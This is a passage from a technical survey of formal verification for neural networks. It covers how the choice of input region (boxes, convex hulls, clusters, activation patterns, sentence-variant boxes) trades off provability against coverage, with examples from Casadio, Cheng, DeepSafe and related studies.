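An implausible counterexample shows that the property is false somewhere in the envelope, so no sound verifier can prove it for the whole envelope. The network may still be correct on every real input, or it may fail on some that the verifier never reached, because the search usually stops at the first counterexample. Dismissing the counterexample as implausible therefore does not prove the property for real inputs, and finding more implausible counterexamples would not show that the network fails on any real input.

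Making progress requires removing the implausible point from the envelope and running the verifier again. This can be easy if the point lies in a corner of a box, because a single linear inequality can cut off a corner that contains no data. No linear inequality can remove a point of the convex hull without also removing a training point, because any inequality that all the training points satisfy is also satisfied by their weighted averages. Excess between the data points, such as double exposures and shortened embeddings, therefore calls for several smaller regions or an envelope drawn in a different space.

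## Choosing between raw inputs, embeddings and hidden layers

One can draw an envelope around the values at any stage of a network's computation. If we split the network into a first part h and a second part g, its output for a raw input x is g(h(x)). If a verifier proves a property of g(z) for every z in an envelope S, the network's output has that property for every raw input x whose h(x) lies in S. This holds however complicated h is, as long as the deployed system computes the same h.

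The verifier then has to analyse only g, which can be a few small layers at the end of a very large network. The drawback is that one must run h on a photograph or sentence to tell whether the proof covers it.

### Raw inputs and reduced inputs

An envelope around raw inputs does not depend on the network, so after retraining one can keep the envelope and its measured coverage and rerun only the verifier. But the verifier has to handle every layer. Simple shapes also fit photographs badly, because the hull contains almost no new photographs and the box contains mostly noise.

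Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps only the first k. Its effect on a proof depends on whether the network takes the reduced input or the original one.

If the network reads only the k numbers, the projection serves as h, and the proof covers every raw input whose projection lies in the envelope, whatever its discarded part. This can greatly improve coverage. For the 1,904 sentences discussed earlier, going from 384 numbers to 30 would lower the bound on a box's expected miss rate from 40.3% to 3.1%, provided that separate data determined the directions. But the network can no longer distinguish sentences that differ only in the discarded directions, even if they belong to different classes.

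If the network still takes all the original numbers as input, an envelope in k dimensions covers only a flat slice of its input space. Keeping one direction for the six points used earlier gives the line segment from (−3, −3) to (3, 3), which misses the data points (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Real inputs almost always have a small component in the discarded directions, so the slice contains almost none of them. Adding bounds on that component fixes this but brings back all the original dimensions, although many are now narrow.

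### The embedding gap

A system that classifies sentences often has an encoder E, which turns a sentence s into a vector, and a small classifier N, which classifies that vector, so the output is N(E(s)). Casadio and colleagues verify only N, which has about 10,000 parameters, and not the encoder, which is a far larger network.

Because of the embedding gap described earlier, hardly any of the vectors in a region are embeddings of valid sentences. A region can therefore pass verification even if the only sentences it contains are from the training data.

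The term also covers encoder mistakes, such as placing two sentences with different meanings close together, which can put sentences of the wrong class in the region. The verifier's answer doesn't show either problem, so someone has to embed new sentences, count how many fall inside the region and check what they mean.

Casadio and colleagues contrast this with computer vision, where they say every point in the space corresponds to a valid image. A screen can display any array of pixel values, but nearly all of them are noise, so images have much the same problem.

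An envelope fitted to hidden-layer values can also contain points that no input produces. The small network from the first section computes the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For x between −1 and 1, the two hidden values are never both positive, so they lie on two edges of a unit square. No input produces the corner (1, 1), but the min-max box contains it and so gives an upper bound of 2 on the output. The convex hull of the hidden values is a triangle on which the output is at most 1, the true maximum. Fitting the envelope after the first layer can therefore work well, but the tightness of the bound still depends on the envelope's shape.

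### Audi's waypoint network

Cheng and colleagues studied a driving network that computes the car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. Audi developed it as a standby for a conventional system that detects objects and lane markings. One property Cheng's team wanted to prove was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

The part about steering is easy to write as linear inequalities on the output, but nobody can express "the road bends right" as constraints on pixels. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a classifier c, on images labelled by people. It reads the activations z at a layer near the output and returns 1 if the road bends right. The method requires c to be correct on all of its training images and assumes that it is also correct on every other input.

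Under that assumption they prove two lemmas, in which g stands for the layers after z:

1. If no vector z has both c(z) = 1 and a forbidden output g(z), the network is safe whenever the road bends right.
2. It is enough to check the vectors in a set S, provided that S contains the activations of every possible input.

Lemma 1 holds because every image produces some vector z. Its condition is usually too demanding because it also covers activations that no image could produce. For Lemma 2, one can compute S by propagating sound bounds for the whole pixel range through the early layers. Those bounds are loose, and S still has to include the activations of noise images.

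Cheng and colleagues instead used a smaller set built around the activations of the training images. The images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, with variations in weather and lane. The proof applies to a new image only if its activations lie in this set and the classifier classifies the bend correctly. A monitor in the car can check the first condition but not the second.

The layers after z consisted of ReLU units, which compute max(0, v), and batch normalisation, which only rescales and shifts values once the network is trained. The team could therefore encode these layers exactly as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

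As described earlier, this set-up produced a proof that the network's suggested steering is never far left on a right bend, but no proof that it is never straight ahead. The encoding was exact, so loose bounds on the neurons cannot explain the failure. The network or the envelope may be responsible, and so may the classifier, if it outputs "bends right" for activations that no right bend produces.

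### When the classifier is wrong

Cheng and colleagues also consider a classifier that makes mistakes. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it. The proof does not apply to such images, so the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ.

This number can be misleading when right bends are rare. If 2% of images show a right bend and the classifier misses one in ten of them, γ is 0.2%. The guarantee then holds for 99.8% of all images, but not for a tenth of those showing right bends. Anyone relying on the proof also needs the miss rate among right bends, measured on labelled images that the classifier was not trained on.

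The opposite mistake, reporting a right bend where there is none, keeps the proof sound but makes it harder, because the network would have to avoid steering far left even on some left bends.

The classifier failed for some properties. When the team trained one to detect traffic in adjacent lanes from the late layers, it did little better than chance. They attribute this to networks with low-dimensional outputs discarding information they don't need to compute those outputs. An earlier layer may still contain the information, but the verifier must then analyse more of the network. It seems sensible to choose the latest layer from which a classifier can still detect the property reliably.

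A late-layer proof also provides little evidence about how well the early layers represent the scene. Suppose someone alters the road markings so that a right bend produces the activations of a left bend. The classifier then outputs "no", so the proof no longer restricts the steering. If the activations are still inside the envelope, the monitor raises no warning. However, if an image's activations lie in the envelope and the classifier labels them a right bend, the proof guarantees that the network will not steer far left, even if the image is pure noise.

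### Boxes, octagons and balls around activations

A small example shows why Cheng and colleagues sometimes added bounds on the differences between adjacent neurons to their min-max box.

Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 1 on the training images but never differ by more than 0.1. If the next layer subtracts one from the other, the box allows a result of 1, while the bound on the difference limits it to 0.1. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, but only 99 are adjacent, so storing bounds for just the adjacent pairs takes little memory. A monitor can compute all of these differences with a single instruction.

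Using adjacent pairs is mostly a convenience. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so the most useful pairs may not be adjacent. Bounds on differences also miss some relationships. In the absolute-value network, the point (1, 1) satisfies every bound on the difference between the two hidden values, and only a bound on their sum excludes it.

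Henzinger and colleagues compared shapes fitted to activations for another purpose, detecting images of classes the network had never learned. On MNIST, they fitted balls, octagons and boxes to the same layer. Balls did poorly because they have the same radius in every direction, while neurons have very different ranges. Octagons fit more tightly than boxes, so they can catch more unfamiliar images but may also reject more familiar ones.

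Boxes in four layers at once detected more unfamiliar images than octagons in one layer, with fewer false warnings, and took 2 seconds compared with 121 for the octagons. The two methods differ in the number of layers as well as the shape, so this result does not show that boxes are better than octagons in the same layer. If the times refer to all 10,000 test images, as seems likely, the octagon check takes about 12 milliseconds per image, which is fast enough for many systems. Verification aims to prove a property rather than detect unfamiliar images, so an octagon that is slow to check is still worth using if the proof succeeds on it and fails on the box.

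Verification could also use several layers, starting from a box at the earliest chosen layer and requiring later activations to stay inside their own boxes. Each additional box removes some activations that real inputs never produce, but may also exclude some new inputs. If four boxes each exclude 1% of new inputs, together they exclude at most 4%.

### Whether new inputs fall inside the hull at a late layer

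Balestriero and colleagues found that new images fall outside the hull in both pixel space and embedding space. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, measured something different and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that most test images lie inside the hull at the last hidden layer.

Balestriero and colleagues used ResNet18, an image network whose embedding has 512 numbers. They randomly selected 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers and checked whether each test image lay in the hull of the training images. As with the projected images earlier, the share of test images inside the hull is an upper limit on the share for the full embedding.

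Bonnasse-Gahot trained fully connected and convolutional networks whose last hidden layer had 128 neurons, then trained an autoencoder on that layer's activations. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input from a compressed code, the few numbers in its narrow middle layer. To see how many numbers the code needed, he replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured the network's accuracy. Eight numbers, or in some cases four, were enough to preserve accuracy. He tested hull membership using this code rather than the 128 activations.

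| Space | Dimensions | MNIST test images inside | CIFAR test images inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 embedding, selected coordinates | 10 | 95% | 92% |
| ResNet18 embedding, selected coordinates | 20 | 52% | 21% |
| ResNet18 embedding, selected coordinates | 30 | 14% | 0% |
| Autoencoder code | 2 to 8 | nearly all | nearly all |
| Autoencoder code | 16 | about half | about half |

The results are compatible, and in both studies the share falls similarly as the number of dimensions grows. The ResNet18 figures are for a network pretrained on ImageNet. An untrained ResNet18 gave similar shares for 10 dimensions, so training contributes little to the high values there.

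The disagreement is about which dimensions to count. Activations, like pictures from a camera circling an object, can lie on a surface that curves through many dimensions even though a few numbers are enough to specify any point on it. Unlike selecting coordinates, the autoencoder can flatten such a surface.

If one draws a hull in the eight-number code and uses the decoder, the second half of the autoencoder, to turn each code into 128 activations, the proof covers only activations that the decoder can produce exactly. Real activations differ from their reconstructions, even if only slightly, and matching accuracy on a test set does not show that the output is the same for every input.

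One solution is to put the autoencoder into the deployed network, so that the later layers always receive the reconstruction. The encoder then becomes part of h, and the proof covers every image whose code is in the hull. The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and add bounds on the reconstruction error in all 128 neurons, which enlarges the domain and makes the proof harder.

Being inside the hull is also only weak evidence that the network classifies an input correctly. Using codes of 16 numbers, Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance to the nearest training example predicted errors better than hull membership did. Test images inside the hull but far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified. A verifier searching the hull may well find its counterexamples in regions far from the training data.

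### Training activations are not ordinary samples

The earlier bound for boxes, an expected miss rate of at most 2d/(N + 1), requires the N training points and the new point to be exchangeable. Raw inputs can be exchangeable, but their activations generally are not, because the network was trained on the N training inputs and not on the new one. Swapping the new input with a training input before training would have produced a different network.

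The bound can fail badly. As an extreme case, suppose a neuron's value is the distance from the input to the nearest training image. This value is 0 for every training image, so the box around the training activations is the single point 0. Every new image that differs from all the training images falls outside the box, although the formula would give a miss rate of at most 2/(N + 1).

Ordinary networks do not memorise this thoroughly, but their training activations can still be more regular than new ones, which makes an envelope around them look better than it is. Henzinger and colleagues saw false warnings disappear when they added the test images to the data for their boxes. This was inevitable, because they measured false warnings on the same images, and a box always contains the points used to fit it. In one MNIST experiment with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by about 9% also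 removed all the false warnings. The test images determined that percentage too, so fresh images would be needed to find out how many fall outside the larger boxes.

The remedy is to fit the envelope to data that played no part in training. Once the network is fixed, the activations of held-out inputs and new inputs are exchangeable if the inputs are. A box around the activations of 10,000 held-out images in a layer of 128 neurons has an expected miss rate of at most 256/10,001, or 2.6%. Extending the box to include the training activations cannot raise its miss rate. Images used to decide when to stop training, or to choose between networks, count as training data here.

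If held-out data are scarce, one can fit the envelope to the training activations and use the held-out inputs only to count how many have activations inside it. The binomial calculation from the section on coverage then applies. Retraining the network changes the activations, which means refitting the envelope, repeating the count and redoing the proof.

Sentence embeddings can be an exception. If the encoder was fully trained before the task's sentences were collected, it processes those sentences and new ones in the same way, and the bound applies to their embeddings. Fine-tuning the encoder on the task's training sentences removes this advantage.

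### Activation patterns instead of shapes

In 2023, Geng and colleagues proposed regions that contain every image matching a list of neurons that must be on or off. Defining these regions does not require fitting a geometric shape. The list also makes verification easier, because a ReLU unit that must be on passes its input through and one that must be off outputs zero, so the verifier does not have to split either into cases.

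A region defined by conditions on neurons may not be convex in pixel space, and it can consist of several pieces. Conditions on first-layer neurons are linear inequalities on the pixels, so any average of two images that satisfy them also satisfies them. Conditions on later layers can exclude some of these averages. Noise images may also satisfy all the conditions, since no boundary is fitted to exclude them.

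Each neuron is selected for the list separately, so the losses add up, as they do when a box is trimmed separately in each coordinate. With a 99% threshold, 775 of the 980 test images of a 0 match the whole list. This falls to 376 at 95% and 111 at 90%.

This matters for their results on CIFAR-10, where they combined patterns with balls around single images. At the 90% threshold they proved 3 of 7 cases with a radius of 0.12, ten times the usual size. On MNIST, patterns at that threshold matched only 3% to 14% of each digit's test images, so the larger balls may contain few new photographs that also match the pattern.

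Lists mined at 99% contain many neurons that the proof does not need. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove them one at a time. After each removal they run the verifier Marabou again, and they restore the neuron if the proof fails or takes more than five minutes. One pass through the list is enough, because later removals only enlarge the region and cannot rescue a proof that has already failed. They report three digits for a network with 1,024 hidden neurons:

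| Digit | Neurons listed before | Neurons listed after | Test images covered before | Test images covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

This is the strongest coverage result for proved regions of images discussed here. Neurons were removed based on the verifier's answers, not the test images, so the test images still give a fair measure of coverage. For the digit 1, coverage was 1,119 of 1,135 images, which gives a lower bound of about 97.9% at 95% confidence. The improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the 2023 paper reported 84% coverage for the digit 1 at the same threshold, not 70%.

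The original lists also matched training images more often than test images. For the digit 0, the list matched 79.5% of the training images but 71.5% of the test images, a difference too large to be chance. Both the network and the list came from the training images, so either could have caused the gap. After the removals, the gap almost disappeared, with 98.7% of training images and 98.8% of test images matching.

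Removing neurons one by one took more than 700 verifier calls per digit. A randomised version needed about 30 and covered around 93% of test images. Neither method is feasible for VGG-19, a larger image network with 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers. Geng and colleagues instead estimated its important neurons from adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool the network. The resulting patterns rejected every adversarial example in their tests, but this is experimental evidence, not a proof.

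"Minimal" here means that removing any single neuron would break the proof, so removing neurons in a different order could produce a shorter list. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a similar standard for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce some of its behaviour. Removing any single component from its final circuit breaks the match with the full network. Unlike an activation pattern, which selects a set of inputs, a circuit is a smaller network and so cannot serve directly as a verification domain.

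*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns a decision tree and turns each path through it into a rule, such as "if these neurons are on and those are off, the label is 2". To prove a rule, the tool fits one box to the pixels of the training images that satisfy it and another to their activations. Marabou then checks whether any image inside both boxes could receive a different label.

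The tool proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but the rule nearly restates its conclusion. It applies to a layer of ten neurons that appear to be the ten class scores, and it requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202 and the scores of eight other digits to be below 1,800. A rule for the digit 2 used the previous layer, which has 32 neurons. Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three, and the whole process took 20 minutes. When a proof fails, the tool shrinks the region, if necessary to a single training image, where success is certain. Users therefore need to check which region a reported proof covers.

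Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using photographs of cars and trucks, but they did not prove these rules. One rule was meant to identify images that CLIP classifies correctly. On the training images, it accepted 277 of 300 correct cases and no incorrect ones. The test percentages correspond to 69 of 100 correct cases and 34 of 49 incorrect ones, so on new images the rule accepted both at about the same rate. The rule probably overfit, because the decision tree was fitted to only 348 images, with 263,168 activations available as features.

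## Splitting the data into clusters and verifying each region

A single envelope around a varied class has to include the space between its groups of examples, and verifiers may find counterexamples there. Several smaller envelopes can leave that space out. The usual procedure is:

1. Divide the training points of one class into clusters of nearby points.
2. Fit a box, ball or hull to each cluster.
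3. Check each shape for training points of other classes, and shrink or split it until none remain inside.
4. Run the verifier on each region separately.
5. Report the union of the regions for which it found a proof.

Verifying each region separately is valid because a property that holds on every region also holds on their union. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, and a failure on one region doesn't invalidate the proofs for the others. The guarantee then covers only the regions with proofs. Regions for different classes must not overlap, because the network would have to give two labels to any point in both.

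### k-means on six points

The most common clustering method, k-means, starts with k centres, often chosen at random. It assigns every point to its closest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the inertia, the sum of squared distances from the points to their centres, but it can stop at a poor solution. People usually run it from several starting positions and keep the result with the lowest inertia.

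With k = 3 and starting centres at (3, 3), (1, −1) and (−3, −3), the six points used earlier split into three pairs: (3, 3) with (2, 2), (1, −1) with (−1, 1), and (−2, −2) with (−3, −3). The min-max boxes around them are two squares of side 1 and one of side 2. Their total area is 6, compared with 36 for the single box and 12 for the convex hull.

On these three boxes, 3x − y never exceeds 7, so the neuron max(0, 3x − y − 7.5) is always off and the verifier can replace it with zero in every run. The same neuron switches on in part of the single box. Small regions are easier to verify mainly because more neurons can be simplified in this way.

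Splitting the data also lowers coverage. The point (1.5, 1.5) is on the diagonal where most of the data lie, but none of the boxes contains it. All six points now touch a side of their box, whereas only two touched a side of the single box.

### Why splitting lowers coverage

A box in d dimensions has 2d sides, so at most 2d data points determine it. If the partition into k cells is fixed in advance or computed from separate data, the bound on the expected miss rate is 2dk/(N + 1), compared with 2d/(N + 1) for a single box. Keeping the same guarantee with ten times as many boxes therefore takes about ten times as much data.

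The table shows the effect for 3,400 points in 30 dimensions, split evenly among the clusters, assuming that each new point comes from the same distribution as one of the clusters and that its coordinates are independent.

| Clusters | Points per cluster | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,400 | 98% |
| 50 | 68 | 41% |
| 100 | 34 | 17% |
| 250 | about 14 | about 1% |

Real coordinates depend on one another, which raises these figures, but the trend is the same. With 14 points and 60 sides, nearly every training point touches a side of the box, and nearly every new point would fall outside it.

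Clusters with fewer points than dimensions also give flat rotated boxes. One can avoid this by computing a single rotation from the whole dataset and using it for every cluster.

Unlike fitting new shapes to clusters, cutting an existing envelope into pieces keeps everything the envelope contained, so coverage falls only where a proof fails. Complete verifiers already split problems in a similar way. However, halving a 30-dimensional box once in every coordinate gives about a billion pieces, so a verifier has to choose its cuts carefully.

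### Choosing the number of clusters

Class labels can determine how finely to split the data. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) first runs k-means on all classes together, with k equal to the number of labels. It then runs k-means again on every cluster with mixed labels, setting k to the number of labels in that cluster, until each cluster has only one label. This produces many small clusters where classes meet and leaves larger ones elsewhere.

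The region fitted to a cluster can contain points of another class even when the cluster has only one label. The boundaries between k-means clusters are flat, and a ball or box fitted to one cluster can extend across them. Step 3 of the procedure therefore has to check the fitted shape even for single-label clusters.

For boxes around a single class, one can instead raise the number of clusters k until no box contains a training point of another class. In their larger study, Casadio and colleagues combine clustering with shrinking the boxes, which excludes the remaining points of other classes without raising k further.

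A third rule uses only inertia. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, repeatedly increase k by one until the next increase would reduce inertia by less than a chosen fraction τ. For the six points, the lowest possible inertia is 56, 18.5, 6, 2 and 1 for one to five clusters. With τ = 0.6, the rule stops at four clusters because a fifth would reduce inertia by only half. Two of the four clusters are single points, which have no region around them to verify.

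Wu and colleagues measure how much empty space the clustering removes by dividing the box around all the data into a grid. With n data points, they cut each side of non-zero length into n equal parts. They count the cells that the cluster boxes touch and divide by the total. In their example, five points in the plane give 25 cells, and two cluster boxes touch seven of them, or 28%. This is higher than the 12.5% of the area that the boxes fill, because the count rounds up to whole cells.

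They call this share the clustering coverage, but it measures volume, not the probability that a new input falls inside. It is useful for choosing τ. In tests on MNIST, the share hardly changed when τ was close to 0 or 1, so the useful settings were in between.

Wu and colleagues use the boxes to monitor a running network, not for proofs, but their results still show how splitting affects coverage. At the output layer, the boxes accepted almost as many familiar digits as before until τ became very small, in most cases below 0.1. The bound above may explain this, because the layer has only ten values and each digit has about 6,000 training images, so even ten boxes per digit would have an expected miss rate of about 3%. This figure is only indicative, since the network was trained on those images. The sentence data discussed below have far fewer points per dimension.

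Wu and colleagues warn that very small clusters overfit. None of the three rules detects this, because all three use only the training data. It is safer to compare values of k on held-out inputs, run the verifier, and then count how many fresh inputs fall inside the proved regions.

### DeepSafe on aircraft and digits

Gopinath and colleagues turn each cluster into a ball around its mean. They set the radius to the average distance of the cluster's points from the centre, rather than the largest, because inputs near the edge may belong to another class. They assume that every input in the ball has the cluster's label. For each wrong label, the verifier checks separately whether any point in the region scores at least as high for that label as for the right one. It can therefore rule out some wrong labels for a region even if it cannot rule out others.

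Their first test was a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It reads five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and recommends one of five actions, such as a strong left turn or no turn. The team grouped 2,662,704 labelled inputs into 7,100 clusters of two or more points, which left 146 single points. They ranked the clusters by the number of points divided by the radius and examined the 40 densest, running Reluplex, the predecessor of Marabou, for up to 12 hours on each.

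| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proved safe against all four wrong actions | 18 |
| Proved safe against some, timed out on the rest | 9 |
| Timed out on all four | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

These outcomes cover 36 of the 40 clusters, and the 2017 preprint does not account for the other four. The 18 successes are 45% of the clusters examined but 0.25% of all 7,100. The 40 were the densest clusters and probably among the easiest to verify, so one cannot extrapolate from them to the rest.

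The proofs also cover less than the cluster balls. The team formed the clusters with Euclidean distance, which Reluplex cannot express, so they verified an L1 ball of the same radius r instead. This ball contains the points whose absolute coordinate differences from the centre add up to at most r. It lies inside the Euclidean ball because a vector's Euclidean length is never more than the sum of its absolute coordinates. The preprint prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the containment is correct.

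In five dimensions, an L1 ball has about 5% of the volume of a Euclidean ball with the same radius (2⁵/5! divided by π^(5/2)/Γ(7/2)). If a cluster's points are spread evenly over a Euclidean ball, reducing the radius to their average distance from the centre leaves about 40% of them inside, and then switching to the L1 ball leaves 2% of the original points. "Safe" here therefore means safe in the core of a cluster. Real clusters may be more concentrated near their centres, so the loss could be smaller, but one would have to count the points to find out.

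For the six clusters with counterexamples, the network's developers said that a plausible counterexample should share its heading and two speeds with nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. The team repeated the search with these three values fixed, first at the cluster's mean and then at its most common combination. Reluplex found no counterexample on either slice for two clusters, but it did find counterexamples for the other four. Experts judged these to be genuine errors in borderline situations of little practical importance. The first two clusters are still not proved safe, because the slices contain only a small part of each region.

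The second test used the 60,000 MNIST training images. The method produced 4,524 clusters with two or more images and 3,029 with just one, so about 40% of the clusters gave no region. Here the team used L1 distance for both clustering and verification, and again chose the densest clusters.

None of the ten clusters examined was fully safe. In eight, Reluplex found counterexamples for all nine wrong digits. In the two densest, it found them for every wrong digit except the one with the lowest score at the centre. An L1 ball limits the total change across all pixels, which allows large changes to a few of them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether other kinds of balls around the same clusters would pass.

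### Questions to a chatbot

In their 2022 study of "are you a robot?" questions, Casadio and colleagues also tried shrinking the boxes and clustering the data to keep other sentences out. The table shows how many sentences fall inside the boxes.

| Regions | Training questions | Test questions | Other test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 100% | 74.26% | 7.25% |
| One rotated box | 100% | 54.90% | 0.78% |
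| One box, shrunk | 8.19% | 5.15% | 0% |
| One rotated box, shrunk | 79.69% | 39.46% | 0% |
| 29 cluster boxes | 100% | 15.20% | 0% |
| 4 rotated cluster boxes | 100% | 36.52% | 0% |

Excluding every unwanted training sentence took 29 clusters without rotation and four with it. Having fewer clusters kept more points in each box and more than doubled the share of test questions that fell inside the boxes.

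The last row shows that a region's coverage of the training data can be a poor guide to its coverage of new data. The four boxes contain every training question but only 36.52% of the new ones. The shrunk rotated box excludes a fifth of the training questions but contains slightly more of the new ones, although the difference is only 12 sentences out of 408. The percentages in the last column match a test set of 510 other sentences, so each zero there is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6% at 95% confidence.

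The team then ran ERAN, a verifier that propagates approximate bounds through the network, on shrunk boxes and on sets of up to 500 clusters. It verified none of these regions in 384 dimensions. The largest cube it could verify around a test question allowed each coordinate to change by 0.001. The corners of that cube are only 0.02 from its centre, while the closest two sentences in the data were 0.05 apart.

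After the team reduced each embedding to 30 numbers, ERAN verified two small boxes, containing six and three questions. These were essentially one question with different typing errors, such as "who am i chatting with?" and "who am i chatting iwth?". The verification succeeded only for networks trained to be robust. The two boxes contain only nine sentences in total, which a count of verified regions would not show.

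### Verifiability against generalisability

The larger 2025 journal study by Casadio and colleagues measures both sides of this trade-off. Verifiability is the share of regions that the verifier proves, and generalisability is the share of a chosen set of new valid sentences that fall inside the regions. The study adds a second task, recognising medical questions so that a chatbot can decline to give advice. Each embedding has 30 numbers.

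The table gives each reported average volume as the side length of a cube with that volume. The other columns give the share of regions that ERAN verified for a network with ordinary training.

| Regions | Side, robot questions | Proved | Side, medical questions | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shrunk box | 0.46 | 0% | 0.52 | 0% |
| 50 clusters | 0.29 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| 100 clusters | 0.27 | 1.33% | 0.28 | 0% |
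| 200 clusters | 0.22 | 0.52% | 0.24 | 2.10% |
| 250 clusters | 0.20 | 0.41% | 0.22 | 4.08% |
| Cube around each sentence | 0.10 | 0% | 0.10 | 5.00% |
| Tiny cube around each sentence | 0.01 | 88.67% | 0.01 | 97.86% |

Using 250 boxes instead of one reduces the average box volume for robot questions by a factor of about 10¹¹, but the sides only shrink from 0.46 to 0.20. Large numbers of regions became provable only when the sides were about 20 times shorter than that.

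By then the regions were nearly useless because they contained so few variants of the training sentences. To measure generalisability, the team had generated these variants by adding typing errors and changing words, and for medical questions also by rewording. The tiny cubes contained 1.95% of the robot variants and 0.09% (10 of 11,209) of the medical ones. The larger cubes contained 38.47% and 28.49% respectively, and the single shrunk box contained 50.91% and 37.13%. The study does not report these figures for the clusters.

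The verifier may be partly responsible for the poor cluster results. ERAN cannot always prove a true property, and the study did not run a complete verifier on the cluster boxes. On the larger medical cubes, switching from ERAN to Marabou, a complete verifier, raised the share proved from 5.00% to 37.96%. Adversarial training, which searches each region for the point the network handles worst and trains on it, barely improved the cluster results. With ERAN, the highest share proved for any set of cluster boxes was 6%.

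### Regions built from variants of one sentence

Clusters group sentences that happen to be close together in the data. Casadio and colleagues got better results by generating each group from a single sentence. They create several variants that should have the same meaning, embed them along with the original, and fit a box around the resulting points. For example, they make six word-level changes to "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", such as deleting a word, repeating one and changing the tense. The original and its six variants give seven points, which define one box. They repeat this for every sentence in the class.

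The next table compares these boxes with the cubes of side 0.10, using Marabou as the verifier. The medical boxes come from sentences reworded by Polyjuice, a language model. "Robust training" means the best result from adversarial training.

| Regions | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, robust training | Variants inside any region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, cubes | 1.79% | 18.46% | 38.47% |
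| Robot questions, word changes | 11.69% | 45.12% | 47.67% |
| Medical questions, cubes | 37.96% | 62.57% | 28.49% |
| Medical questions, rewordings | 61.57% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

The variant boxes are wide in the directions in which the variants differ and narrow in the others. Their sides average 0.10 for robot questions and 0.12 for medical ones, so their advantage does not come from being smaller. For medical questions, the benefit is almost entirely in verifiability, since the boxes contain only 28 more variants than the cubes.

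The last column counts variants in all regions, proved or not. If proved regions contain as many variants on average as unproved ones, multiplying the last two columns gives a rough estimate of the share of variants covered by a proof. With robust training, this is about 7% for the robot cubes, 22% for the word-change boxes, and 18% and 24% for the two kinds of medical region. For the tiny cubes it is under 2%, even though nearly all of them pass verification.

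Robust training lowered test accuracy by about one percentage point. Adding the variants to the training data instead lowered the share of regions that Marabou proved on medical rewordings from 61.57% to 38.22%. The paper concludes that such augmentation reduces verifiability, although some of its Marabou results for robot questions improved slightly.

Both the verifier and the shape made a large difference. On the medical rewording boxes, with the same robustly trained network, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41%, Marabou 82.24%, ERAN 57.36% and CORA 29.10%. Using zonotopes instead of rotated boxes nearly doubled CORA's share to 55.73%, but the other three verifiers still proved more with boxes.

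### How new are the new sentences?

The variants in these tests come from the same training sentences as the regions, so the tests only measure whether the regions contain other versions of known questions. They do not measure whether the regions contain questions that nobody has collected yet, such as one about an unfamiliar illness.

A later experiment in the same study combined typing errors, word changes and rewordings by the language model Vicuna. It correctly counted only variants inside proved regions. With robust training, these regions contained 10,964 of 15,530 medical variants (70.6%) and 9,530 of 44,013 robot variants (21.65%).

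However, those totals equal the number of variants that the team generated to build the regions, before filtering out the least similar ones. The test therefore appears to count sentences that the boxes were fitted to. This would explain why the percentages are so close to the shares of regions proved, which were 73.47% and 21.89%. The two measures are nearly equal when each region contains almost all of its own variants. Testing on held-out questions from real users would be more informative.

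The variants may also have the wrong meaning, and a box fitted to a bad variant always contains it. Two people each checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions and judged that 20% and 24% no longer belonged to the class. For simple rule-based changes, the figures were about 1% and 5%. These numbers are uncertain because the two people often disagreed about individual sentences.

Casadio and colleagues define embedding error as the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of another class. It was at most 0.09%, or 3 regions out of 3,400. One of the sentences in the wrong region was "You a liar", a variant of "Are you a liar". The low error is reassuring about neighbouring classes, but the measure counts only variants of sentences that started in the other class, so it would not detect a robot question that lost its meaning when Vicuna reworded it.

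The share of regions proved also depended on the encoder. For the medical data, the best result was 73.47% with the small encoder and 24.92% with two larger ones. The paper links this drop to region volume, which was more than 50 orders of magnitude larger with the larger encoders. The side lengths of the filtered medical and robot boxes differ between encoders by a factor of about 50 or more. Part of that could come from a difference in scale, because multiplying every embedding by 50 and dividing the first layer's weights by 50 leaves the verification problem unchanged, so volumes are comparable only within one encoder.

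### Cluster hulls as trust regions

Optimisation over learned models uses a similar construction. Suppose a company has trained a model to predict a product's quality from its recipe, and wants the cheapest recipe whose predicted quality is above some limit. An optimiser tends to find recipes for which the model is wrong, often far from any data. A trust region restricts the search to recipes close to known ones.

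Donato Maragno and colleagues use the convex hull of the data as a trust region, and suggest one hull per cluster when the data form separate groups. One can write the union of hulls as

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the weights in cluster j add up to zⱼ, each zⱼ is 0 or 1, and exactly one zⱼ is 1. The solver thus picks a cluster and averages only points within it. This removes the blends of unrelated examples that a single hull contains.

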